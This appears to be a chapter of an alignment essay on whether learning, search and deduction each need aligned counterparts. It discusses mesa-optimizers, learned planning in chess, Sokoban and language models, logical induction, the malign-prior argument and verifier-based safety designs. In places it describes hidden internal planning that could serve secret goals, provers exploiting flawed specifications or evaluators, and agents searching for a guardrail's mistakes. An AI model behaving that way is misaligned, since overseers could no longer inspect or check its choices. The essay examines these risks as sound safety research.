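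In one example, a long, incorrect answer to a problem about laundry ranked first out of 1,000 under the reward model alone but fell to 996th with the penalty. A short, correct answer to another problem rose from 976th to first. The paper compared three ways of choosing among 512 answers from a small Llama model on three tests. The penalty was trained only on one of them, GSM8K, and the other two contain harder problems.

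| Accuracy when choosing by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On the two harder tests, the best method ignored the reward model and chose the most typical-looking answer. The reward model failed severely on these tests, and choosing typical answers worked better partly because those answers followed the required format.

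The penalty would help Finch's clients less. A contract with a clause in the thirteenth month can look like any other contract, so the penalty might not lower its forecast at all. But it could lower the forecast of an unusual but honest plan enough that the plan isn't chosen, even if it was the best of the thousand.

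## When a network learns to search inside itself

Quantilizers and pessimistic selection both act on a search that ordinary code runs around a model. The developer writes the loop, decides how many options it compares, and can see the scores. But a network can also learn to search within its own computation, where the developer has no loop to adjust. Finch's model might compare a dozen plans internally before writing down the one Finch sees. If training can produce such planners, learning and planning may not be separate techniques, and planning may not need its own aligned counterpart.

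A network searches internally if it represents possible actions, works out where they lead, and uses the results to choose. Memorised heuristics can lead to the same choice without search. For example, a chess network may attack the king and queen at once with a knight because it recognises a pattern that usually wins material, or because it has worked out that the king has to move and the knight can then take the queen. The move is the same either way, so researchers have to examine the network's computation to find out whether it searched.

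### Mesa-optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of the risk. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches for options that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The definition depends on how a system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because the person who designed it did the searching.

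Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for good weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and the loss or reward it optimizes is the base objective. If the resulting network is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it uses in its search is its mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good results in training.

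Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes is red. A network that searches for routes to doors will earn the same reward as one that searches for routes to red things. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, the second network will navigate just as skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

Inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers want. If Finch trained a model to maximise its twelve-month forecast, which omits the penalties, outer alignment would fail. If Finch corrected the forecast but the model had learned to look for long contracts because they usually scored well, inner alignment would fail.

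Hubinger and colleagues expect mesa-optimizers mainly where tasks vary a lot, and they give a simple model of why. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Training has *P* bits to spend on *N* situations that each need a different solution. A network able to do *x* bits of search at run time costs *f*(*x*) bits to find, and the remaining bits go into tuning the network for each situation. Each situation then gets

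(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits in total, and the model assumes that training picks the *x* that makes this largest. Suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². With 10 situations, tuning alone gives each one 1,000 bits, and adding internal search raises this only to 1,002.5. With 100 situations, search raises the total from 100 to 125, and with 1,000 situations it raises it from 10 to 100. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the model's assumptions are questionable.

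They also expect a preference for simple solutions to favour internal search, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space than a long list of turns. Limiting computation at run time has the opposite effect, since stored heuristics are faster. Gradient descent works in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of its parts are in place.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

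Leela Chess Zero is a chess program built like AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off its tree search and studied the network alone. The network still has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess without search. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. Each puzzle has a best line of at least three moves, counting both sides, so the third move is the player's second.

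The main experiment used activation patching. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position with a different best move, then copied part of the second computation into the first. If this changes the output a lot, the replaced part held information the network needed. Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. Replacing the numbers for the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. Among the remaining squares, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the largest effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

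Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small program that predicts the third move from the network's internal numbers. It correctly predicted where the move would land 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

This is good evidence that the network looks ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines, which would be closer to search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence that the network does compare several lines, and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position.

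The experiments show much less about the network's goals. The researchers selected puzzles that the network solves, so they would not have seen a goal that sometimes conflicts with winning. The network had learned from the results of tree searches by an earlier version of Leela, so its look-ahead is distilled from an external search.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined 8,648 puzzles that the same network gets wrong even though one of its intermediate layers prefers the right move. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. But 87.3% of them involved sacrificing a piece, and the later layers increasingly favoured safer-looking moves. When the researchers pushed the network away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

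So finding a planner inside a network doesn't prove that the planner controls what the network does. Someone who found the look-ahead and used its answer to predict the network's move would have been wrong in every one of these puzzles. Here a learned habit of caution blocked winning moves, but in another system a similar habit could block a harmful plan, or a different habit could block a good one.

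### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes through a warehouse onto marked targets. It can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards alone. Unlike Leela's network, it had no tree search to imitate, and nobody had given it a model of the game.

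The researchers trained probes to read whether the agent would push a box off each square, and in which direction. Together, the predicted pushes formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed them when they turned out to be blocked. The routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if the network uses the time to search.

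To test whether the plans control behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the network's activity to represent the long route. Edits to the last layer made the agent walk the long way 98.8% of the time and push a box the long way 80.6% of the time. Random edits of the same size did so 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a similar network in more detail and found that 59 of its 96 channels (grids of numbers that cover the board) store plans. Erasing the memory of those channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Some of the weights extend a route one square at a time, pass negative signals back from a dead end, and let the stronger of two conflicting routes suppress the weaker. When the researchers multiplied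 the route-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level.

Taufeeque and colleagues call this network a mesa-optimizer, and they compared its values with the reward it was trained on. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, so a long solution earned less reward than a short one. The values stored in the plan channels do not depend on length. The agent still usually takes the shorter route, because the network needs fewer rounds of computation to connect a box to its target along it. The researchers used this fact to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

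The mismatch is harmless, but it would be hard to notice from ordinary play. Part of the agent's preference also lies in the speed of the search, so someone who read only the scores would miss that part. This is the most complete case so far in which researchers have identified both a learned search and what it searches for. But the goal is only to put boxes on targets, and Taufeeque and colleagues say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

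### Planning a rhyme

Experiments on language models test whether a model prepares for a word before writing it, because there is no board on which researchers can draw the model's plan. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. The model's line ended in "rabbit". Internal features representing "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers replaced them with features for "green", the model wrote a line ending in "green". Across 25 poems, injecting a word this way made the model end the line with it 70% of the time. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

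In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used this kind of evidence to define planning. By their definition, a model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word and to choose earlier words that make the later one fit. Being able to predict the later word from the model's activity is not enough. For example, if a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, an observer can predict many later numbers, but the model doesn't need to plan any of them.

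In one task, five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Removing the features for the planned word made successful models worse at these cases.

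Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. When Hanna and Ameisen changed a model's target rhyme, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models seem to choose a rhyme early and then write most of the line without preparing for it.

Models of similar size also differ in where they represent a coming rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night" and to the line break after a line with that rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't respond to the line break, and researchers can't change Llama's rhyme by changing its activity there. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes places where a probe can detect the coming rhyme from places where swapping in activity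 from another couplet changes it, since only a change in the output shows that the model uses the plan.

A rhyme is a goal for one line, and it comes from the prompt. None of these experiments showed a goal that persists from one task to the next. Hanna and Ameisen note that hidden planning could let a model pursue secret goals without revealing them in its text, but they saw little complex planning in Qwen-3. The planning they did see increased with model size and used different mechanisms for different tasks. They also suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage planning more than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model always receives the correct previous words, so it never faces the results of bad planning.

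### Search written out as text

Reasoning models fall between external and internal search. They try an approach, check it and backtrack in text that people can read, but they decide what to try and when to stop.

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues built both external search and this intermediate kind on the same language model, which can predict the value of chess moves and the positions they lead to. In the external version, ordinary code ran a tree search using these predictions. The model's estimated chess rating rose from 2923 without search to 2988 with 100 simulations per move and 3209 with 2,000.

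In the other version, the researchers trained the model to write out a search tree and choose a move in a single response. They call this internal search, although the search takes place in the text the model writes. Playing strength again rose with the size of the tree, and the model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. In one position it first preferred a losing move, then found the only winning one after writing out what would follow from its top three choices.

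In this case, the objective was still set deliberately when the search moved into the model, because the move values in the training data came from chess engines such as Stockfish. Schultz and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to design good value functions for general conversation. Reasoning models usually learn from a reward for the final answer instead, and must learn to judge the steps without being given values for them.

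*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) shows how this can happen in Countdown, a game where players combine numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, they can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After the same reinforcement learning, a small Qwen model solved about 60% of problems and a Llama model of the same size about 30%. Qwen already tended to check its work and backtrack before training, and training strengthened these habits because they led to right answers. Llama caught up once the researchers had fine-tuned it on examples of the same habits, even if every example ended in a wrong answer.

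Early in training, Qwen would write that a result was too high before trying something else. Later it often tried one combination after another until it found the right one, without writing any assessment. It must still have been judging the results, so part of the evaluation had moved from the text into the network. A reader could see which combinations the model tried but not why it rejected them.

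*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) gives a proof that explains why reinforcement learning can teach backtracking when imitation does not. The proof uses a fork with *W* branches, only one of which ends at the target. Each branch has *K* stages, with *L* parallel paths at each stage. A model that has only imitated the shortest correct routes has no training on dead ends. On its way out of one, it keeps reaching junctions where one path leads out and *L* paths lead back in, so reaching the target takes time proportional to *W* × *L*ᴷ. When a model is rewarded for reaching the target quickly, it learns to go straight back to the fork, and the time is proportional to *W* × *K*. With ten branches, ten stages and five parallel paths per stage, and ignoring constant factors, the imitating model's time is about 98 million and the rewarded model's is 100.

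The model in this proof has no mesa-objective, because its steps don't depend on which target it is supposed to reach. It explores one branch after another until a separate checker stops it. A system can therefore become very good at backtracking without representing a goal, so a reasoning model that tries, checks and backtracks is not necessarily a mesa-optimizer.

### One technique or two?

The Sokoban network became a planner through learning alone, and Leela's network learned to do part of what a tree search does. On one reading, this shortens the list of techniques that need an aligned counterpart. If a network can be trained to be aligned, the planner inside it will be aligned too. That planner may even be safer than an external search, because it can use everything the network has learned to judge a plan. Finch's forecasting program can't account for anything after its end date, but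 a model that compared plans internally could detect the penalty clause and reject the plan because it would hurt the client, much as Turner thinks a sensible agent would.

The other reading is that search still needs an evaluator, and this one is learned and stored in the network's weights. Finch can read its forecasting program and extend it to cover the whole contract, but it can't do that with a criterion a language model has learned. Selection also works the same way whether Finch's code or the network compares the plans, so the more plans the network compares, the more likely it is to choose a rare harmful one that it scores too highly. The search problem would then remain as part of the learning problem.

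Both readings imply that there is no separate search program to align. They differ on whether training that makes a network's ordinary behaviour safe also makes its search safe. To test this, researchers could give a model tasks with a known flaw in the scoring, let it think for different lengths of time, and count how often its plans exploit the flaw. If the rate rises as the model thinks for longer, search needs its own solution. If the rate stays flat or falls, the model's alignment extends to its search, at least for that flaw.

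Another test is to find a model's criterion, use it to predict what the model will do when its possible goals would lead to different actions, and check the prediction. In the maze example, that means replacing the red doors with blue ones. Taufeeque and colleagues did something similar with route length. But the chess puzzles show that researchers also have to check whether the search determines the output. And if planning in language models consists of many small mechanisms, as Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3, there may be no single criterion to find. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a model that searches would have a coherent objective, but they also said it was unclear whether search is enough to produce one.

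Developers can influence how much search a network learns to do. Hubinger and colleagues suggest writing the search by hand and having the network supply only the objective, so that searching internally would improve its performance less. This would be a reason to want an aligned form of external search even if learning could take over planning. It is also a problem for Harrow, which gave up external search because it was unsafe. If Harrow trains its model on purchasing results, the model becomes more likely to learn to search internally, where Harrow can't see it. However, a network can learn to search internally even when it is paired with a hand-written search. Leela's network learned to look ahead because it was trained to predict what such a search would choose.

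## Whether deduction is a separate source of danger

A planner compares options against a criterion that its developers wrote or the network learned, but a valid deduction involves no such criterion. If the premises are true, so is the conclusion, whoever draws it and for whatever purpose. It is therefore puzzling that Cotra's summary of amplification calls for an aligned version of logic.

It is less puzzling if we divide deduction into four activities:

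- checking a proof, which means confirming that every step follows from earlier ones;
- finding a proof, which means searching through the possible steps;
- assigning probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted;
- deciding what to ask, which means choosing the statements that are worth the effort.

Checking a deduction is mechanical, but the other activities involve choices, such as what to prove, and a system can make those choices badly or with the wrong aim. Suppose Harrow asks its model whether a contract is safe, and the model proves a hundred statements about delivery dates but none about penalties. Harrow then signs a bad contract even though everything the model proved is true.

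### Goals that nobody can check

Christiano writes in *Learning and logic*, an essay on Arbital, that machine learning works best when a developer can measure success. But people will also want machines to find things out, such as the mass of a new particle, when there is no independent way to tell whether the answer is right. Logic is the simplest case, because a logical goal can be exact even when nobody can check an answer.

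His example is a program *f* that is easy to write but needs far too much computation to run. It takes two inputs, *x* and *y*, and returns 0 or 1. Given *x*, the task is to find a *y* such that *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1. For instance, Finch could write a program that simulates supermarket *x* under purchasing plan *y* for 30 years and returns 1 if the supermarket stays solvent. If one run takes a month, testing 1,000 plans takes 83 years. The program determines the answer for each plan, so Finch needs no new data, only a way to estimate the answer without running it.

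A simulation of only the first 12 months takes about a day, so Finch could run thousands of them on many computers and train a model to predict the results. The model might predict them very well without having learned anything about penalty clauses that start in the thirteenth month. Christiano is sceptical of relying on this kind of transfer from easy cases to hard ones, because nobody can tell whether it has worked. Training on people's best guesses about the hard cases would not help much either, because the model would learn to predict the guesses.

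He also doubts that hand-written theorem provers will keep up with machine learning. Logic is useful for stating a problem but is often a poor way to solve it. For example, someone who learns several facts about the order of three objects does better to picture the objects on a line than to list every inequality. A learning system can discover such representations for itself.

Christiano wants a method that performs as well on logical problems as reinforcement learning does when it is rewarded for solving similar problems. If a reinforcement learner can argue persuasively that a theorem is true when rewarded for doing so, a logical reasoner should be able to assign that theorem a high probability. This is a reason to want an aligned counterpart for deduction, even though logic has no motives. Without one, the best deductive abilities may be available only inside agents that use them to pursue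 rewards, leaving people without an equally good way to apply them to their own questions.

### A predictor and a challenger

Christiano's tentative solution trains two systems against each other. A predictor *P* assigns probabilities to logical sentences, and a challenger *A* looks for inconsistencies among those probabilities. In each round, *A* picks a consistency check and the sentences to test, and *P* gives each sentence a probability without seeing the others. If the probabilities violate the check, *P* is penalized based on how far they are from the nearest consistent set, and *A* is rewarded.

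There are four checks:

1. **Splitting.** For any sentences φ and ψ, *P*(φ) = *P*(φ and ψ) + *P*(φ and not ψ). If *P* gives a supermarket a 70% chance of staying solvent, a 50% chance of staying solvent while sales rise, and a 35% chance of staying solvent while they don't, the parts add up to 85% and *P* loses the round.
2. **Instances.** If φ holds for every *x*, adding one particular case should not change its probability. "Every plan costs over $1 million" is exactly as likely as "every plan costs over $1 million, and so does plan 37."
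3. **Equivalence.** Two sentences that are obviously equivalent must have the same probability.
4. **Observations.** Any fact the system has observed must have a probability of 1.

If a predictor passed every possible check, its probabilities would come from a single coherent distribution over the ways things could be, given the observations. No real predictor will pass them all, but the checks can still correct it on questions whose answers nobody knows. The challenger can go through a computation one step at a time and penalise *P* wherever the probabilities it assigns to consecutive steps are inconsistent.

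The challenger can also take shortcuts. Suppose *P* believes that a property holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for a number it also holds for the next, but doubts that it holds for 1,000,000. The challenger can ask about 500,000, then about the middle of whichever half contains the disagreement, and so on. After about 20 questions, it will find a number for which *P* believes the property holds but doubts that it holds for the next, so the system doesn't have to be given a rule for mathematical induction.

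*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies a similar method to predictions about real events. One of its measures of inconsistency is based on arbitrage, where a trader bets against the forecaster's probabilities in a way that makes money whatever happens.

Christiano thought his scheme's most serious defect was relevance, and wrote that without a solution "the whole thing is useless." *P* will always have some inconsistencies and *A* will always be able to find them, so training never ends. It only ensures that *P* becomes consistent on the questions *A* tends to ask. If *A* can win easily with questions about prime numbers, *P* may become very good at prime numbers and remain very bad at purchasing plans.

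He considered rewarding *A* more for errors on sentences that *P* believes are correlated with the question of interest, training a separate function to score relevance, and rewarding *A* for finding errors in simple sentences. He saw no principled reason why the relevance rewards should work, and simplicity can't replace relevance because *P* would have to notice every simple argument instead of just the useful ones.

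Another defect is that the checks accept only strict logical inconsistencies, while people also rely on analogy, statistics and rough plausibility. Human judges could instead decide which of *P*'s beliefs fit together badly, which would also let the system deal with questions outside logic. But then *A* would gain from manipulating or deceiving the judges, the kind of conflict that Christiano had hoped symbolic reasoning might avoid.

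### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a more complete theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved statements. Ordinary probability theory can't do this well because it requires anything that follows from a statement to be at least as likely as the statement. Every theorem follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal reasoner would have to be certain of every theorem immediately, including those nobody has proved.

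"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. A slow process proves theorems one after another while traders buy and sell shares, using any strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly (in polynomial time). The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

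This one condition has many consequences. For example, every price must eventually settle. If the price of some statement kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy a share at 40, sell it at 60, and repeat this forever, never risking more than the price of one share. The criterion rules out such a trader, so the price can't keep moving like that.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the settled prices are logically consistent, and that prices reflect patterns long before the patterns are proved, such as a program's outputs always falling in a certain range. If nobody can predict the later digits of π efficiently, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. A logical inductor also comes to give more weight to its future beliefs than to its present ones.

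They also describe an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it combines the strategies of more and more traders, limiting how much each can lose, and then looks for prices at which the combined strategy can make at most a tiny profit.

The guarantees apply in the long run, and no general method can compute how long that takes. If someone could compute when the price of each provable statement would permanently rise above 99%, 99.9% and so on, they could use those times to determine whether any given statement has a proof, which is impossible in general. The algorithm also uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose what to reason about, so logical induction leaves Christiano's relevance problem unsolved. Neither scheme explains how a system with limited time should pick the questions that matter to its users.

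### Changing through thought alone

The best reason to treat deduction as a separate danger is that it can change what a system believes and does without any new data. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a coin, which only looking at the coin can settle, from uncertainty about the 87,653rd digit of π, which anyone can settle by thinking. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, an essay on how AI abilities and values generalise, gives the example of a group of mathematicians who are locked in a building for a month with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics.

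This could be a problem for alignment training because developers shape a model's behaviour with examples and rewards. Suppose Harrow's model has learned the bankruptcy rules and every contract in use, and deduces that a particular combination of contracts would let a supermarket escape its debts to small suppliers. Nobody trained the model on this option because nobody had thought of it. The model's next action depends on how its training generalises to an option that its own reasoning created. The essay describes a view that something similar happened to people on a large scale, when human reasoning produced science and technology that gave them options their evolved desires had never been tested against.

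Taylor had a related worry about ALBA, writing in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* that agents "don't just learn, they reason". Taylor compared learning to being an investor who looks for signs of a successful project, and reasoning to being an entrepreneur who has to run one. Elsewhere, Taylor stressed that some rules of reasoning work far beyond the cases where anyone gets feedback. For instance, astronomers make sound predictions about distant galaxies that they can observe only indirectly.

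An unaligned developer could search for such rules by brute force, keeping whichever agents do well on small problems and hoping they also do well on large ones. An agent found this way could reason well but have the wrong goals. Aligned developers would need some other way to get equally good rules.

These arguments show that reasoning can take a model beyond its training, but learning and search can do that too. Deduction differs in that the model may reach a new situation without any unusual input, so developers who monitor only the inputs would not notice. If the model reasons in readable text, they could examine the reasoning, but planning inside the network is much harder to inspect.

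### Could an ideal predictor be malign?

According to another argument, even perfect inductive reasoning could be dangerous. The argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, an idealised method of prediction based on all possible computer programs. A program *p* of |*p*| bits gets a weight proportional to 2^(−|*p*|), so each extra bit halves its weight. The method predicts what comes next using the weights of the programs that would have produced the data so far. No computer can run the method in full, because that would require determining which programs ever finish.

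Christiano argued in 2016 that this prior could be "malign", and Mark Xu explains the argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in a few of them. These beings could realise that someone elsewhere uses the prior to make important decisions. They could then arrange for their universe to output accurate predictions of that person's data until a crucial decision, when it would output a false prediction to influence what the person decides.

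The prior ignores how long a program takes to run, so simulating an entire universe carries no penalty. If the beings' program is 10 bits shorter than the best honest one, it gets 1,024 times as much weight. Xu guesses that a universe with such beings might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify, compared with about a million bytes for the data surrounding an important decision. The treachery adds nothing to the program's length because the beings decide on it themselves.

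*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the beings live inside computable programs, so they can't compute the prior or simulate anyone who uses it. They could at most study people who use a practical approximation. But a practical method would favour programs that run quickly, and a program that has to simulate a universe before making its first prediction is extremely slow. A commenter replied that the beings could influence a process without reproducing it, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals of trustworthiness the government looks for without building a copy of it.

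Taylor didn't expect a penalty on slow programs to solve the problem. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor points out that a hypothesis can reason abstractly about the outside universe instead of simulating it in detail, and that abstract reasoning can be both short and fast.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes some years of doubt and concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed, but that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice". For the prior to be malign, the beings in the argument would need a simple universe, a great deal of computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes.

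In the discussion, one commenter proposed a computable version that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. Its total extra error, compared with any good predictor of that kind, is at most about the length of that predictor in bits. Another commenter thought this did not rule out treachery, since a program with goals can wait for the right moment, and a rough calculation supports this objection. If the good predictor is 10,000 bits long, and giving the true outcome a probability of only one in 1,000 adds about 10 bits of error, the limit allows 1,000 such errors, and one might be enough if it came at the wrong time.

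*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* makes the argument with little of the mathematics. People ask an honest oracle whether their president will be satisfied in ten years if they go to war with some aliens, or if they give in to the aliens' demands. The oracle expects that people would win the war. But it also concludes that it is probably in a simulation, run to influence oracles like itself, and that the simulators probably favour the aliens. It therefore predicts that the president will be satisfied if they give in. The oracle has no bad motive, and its calculation may be correct. The essay suggests that people should have asked for expected values, weighted by how much a decision matters if it is real. It doubts that the problem will matter in practice any time soon.

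In the Solomonoff version, the danger comes from a contest between programs, where some of the successful ones contain agents with their own goals. A commenter on *am i confused* points out that a more practical form of this is the risk of mesa-optimizers in trained networks, so the Solomonoff version is mainly a reason to worry about learning. The oracle is a better example of a danger from reasoning itself, but it depends on people acting on a number without seeing the reasoning behind it, which could have led them to reject the answer.

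### Machine-checked mathematics

The case against a separate danger is that modern provers get their power from learning and search, and a checker can reject their mistakes. Christiano asked Dai whether people should distrust an opaque program that solves logical puzzles. Dai answered that an AI could safely use such a program for certain purposes because the AI can verify the solutions. Christiano has also said that it's hard to imagine a useful logical technique other than letting an agent run for longer. If he is right, an aligned learner that can reason for a long time may already be most of the counterpart that deduction needs.

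AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, fits this account well. It is modelled on AlphaZero, with proof steps in place of moves and Lean in place of the rules of the game. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, though it needed days of computation. For the hardest problems, it generated millions of variants of each and trained on those before returning to the original.

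AlphaProof therefore improves through thought alone, but it still gets feedback, because Lean can check its work on every variant. In mathematics, a system can produce its own training data and a checker can keep that data accurate. *Sharp Left Turn* argues that such perfect external judgment exists only in narrow areas, and that economics, law and moral philosophy have nothing similar. Mathematicians worked for centuries without such a checker, relying on their sense of which ideas are plausible. A system that developed the same sense for law could also make progress without one, and its developers would have to decide whether to trust its judgment.

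On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of new results by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the release covers 372 of about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI gave the model. The model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. A complete Lean proof accompanies 42% of the results. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

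These results support Taylor's claim that good reasoning can go beyond feedback, since nobody could have trained the model on answers that didn't exist. They also count against Christiano's doubts about transfer from easy problems to hard ones, at least in mathematics. But the model failed on about nine in ten problems, and people could tell the successes from the failures because they could check the proofs. Finch's 30-year simulation offers no similar check. There may be no short proof that a supermarket stays solvent, so a confident wrong answer would look the same as a confident right one.

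Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. Confirming this becomes more important as AI does more of the translation into formal language. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that this skill is changing mathematics.

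Suppose Finch asks for a proof that every plan meeting its conditions costs less than $10 million. If two of the conditions contradict each other, no plan can meet them both, so the statement has no counterexamples and is true, and Lean will accept the proof. A prover rewarded for each accepted proof will tend to find such mistakes because a contradiction makes the proof easy, much as AlphaEvolve found flaws in its evaluators.

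Even a correct formal statement may cover only part of a result. In December 2026, OpenAI published six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the public Lean proof establishes one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI also states in the papers that there are infinitely many, so a reader who relies on the Lean proof needs to know which theorem it covers.

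Having a certificate also doesn't mean that people understand the result. OpenAI released its October 26 results, which include a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, as "raw research data". In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it describes asking outside experts to organise groups to make sense of the results.

A true statement can be dangerous to know. Suppose a prover finds a fast attack on a cipher that banks rely on, and proves that the attack works. Lean would check that proof the same way it would check a proof that the cipher is secure.

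This danger does come from deduction, but aligned motives would not remove it. A well-meaning human cryptographer who found the same attack would also have to decide whom to tell. Under Christiano's test, the problem is therefore outside the task of aligning a technique, though it still affects who gains influence. The machine-checked results are also little evidence about the motives of the systems that produced them, because Lean would accept a valid proof whatever the system's goals.

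### Inference as the safe component

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose using this indifference to motives to make AI safer. Their designs have three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an AI's actions, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. People don't have to trust the AI that suggested the actions, because they can check the proof.

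For Finch, the specification might be that no client pays more than $1 million in penalties. Finch could generate any number of plans but carry out only those proven to meet the specification. If the world model includes every clause of every contract, no plan whose hidden penalties exceed the limit will pass. But if the model covers only the first 12 months, the verifier may prove a disastrous plan safe without making any logical mistake. The design makes checking reliable, but its safety also depends on whoever writes the specification and builds the world model.

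*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts instead of pursuing goals. One part generates theories about the world from data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. The system could assist human researchers or act as a guardrail for a separate AI agent, blocking any proposed action that it estimates is too likely to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring its answers closer to the correct probabilities.

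This would address the problem Christiano posed with *f* by giving developers an estimate where no proof is available. It also faces the difficulties he raised. The predictor may learn mostly from questions with known answers, and someone has to choose the questions it answers about a plan. An agent that searches for plans the guardrail will approve would also be searching for the guardrail's mistakes. The malign-prior argument is also relevant, because the design is meant to perform roughly the kind of ideal inference the argument concerns. A predictor with a limited set of theories and a readable explanation for each answer would be less exposed to it, though.

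Both designs could also rule out valuable opportunities. Finch can probably get proofs about delivery routes, where a program can calculate every cost, but a contract's value depends on how customers, courts and competitors behave over many years. A rule that allows only proven plans would exclude most contracts, and a guardrail with a strict limit would block many good ones. A competitor that signed those contracts would lose money on some and profit from the rest.

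## The objection that one technique is enough

Learning has played a role in every part of the argument so far, so premise 1, that AI systems get their capability from several techniques, may be wrong. Search often fails because a learned evaluator overrates something, the planners inside chess and Sokoban networks come from training, and modern theorem provers get much of their skill from learning. If learning supplies nearly all of the capability, it might be the only technique that needs an aligned counterpart.

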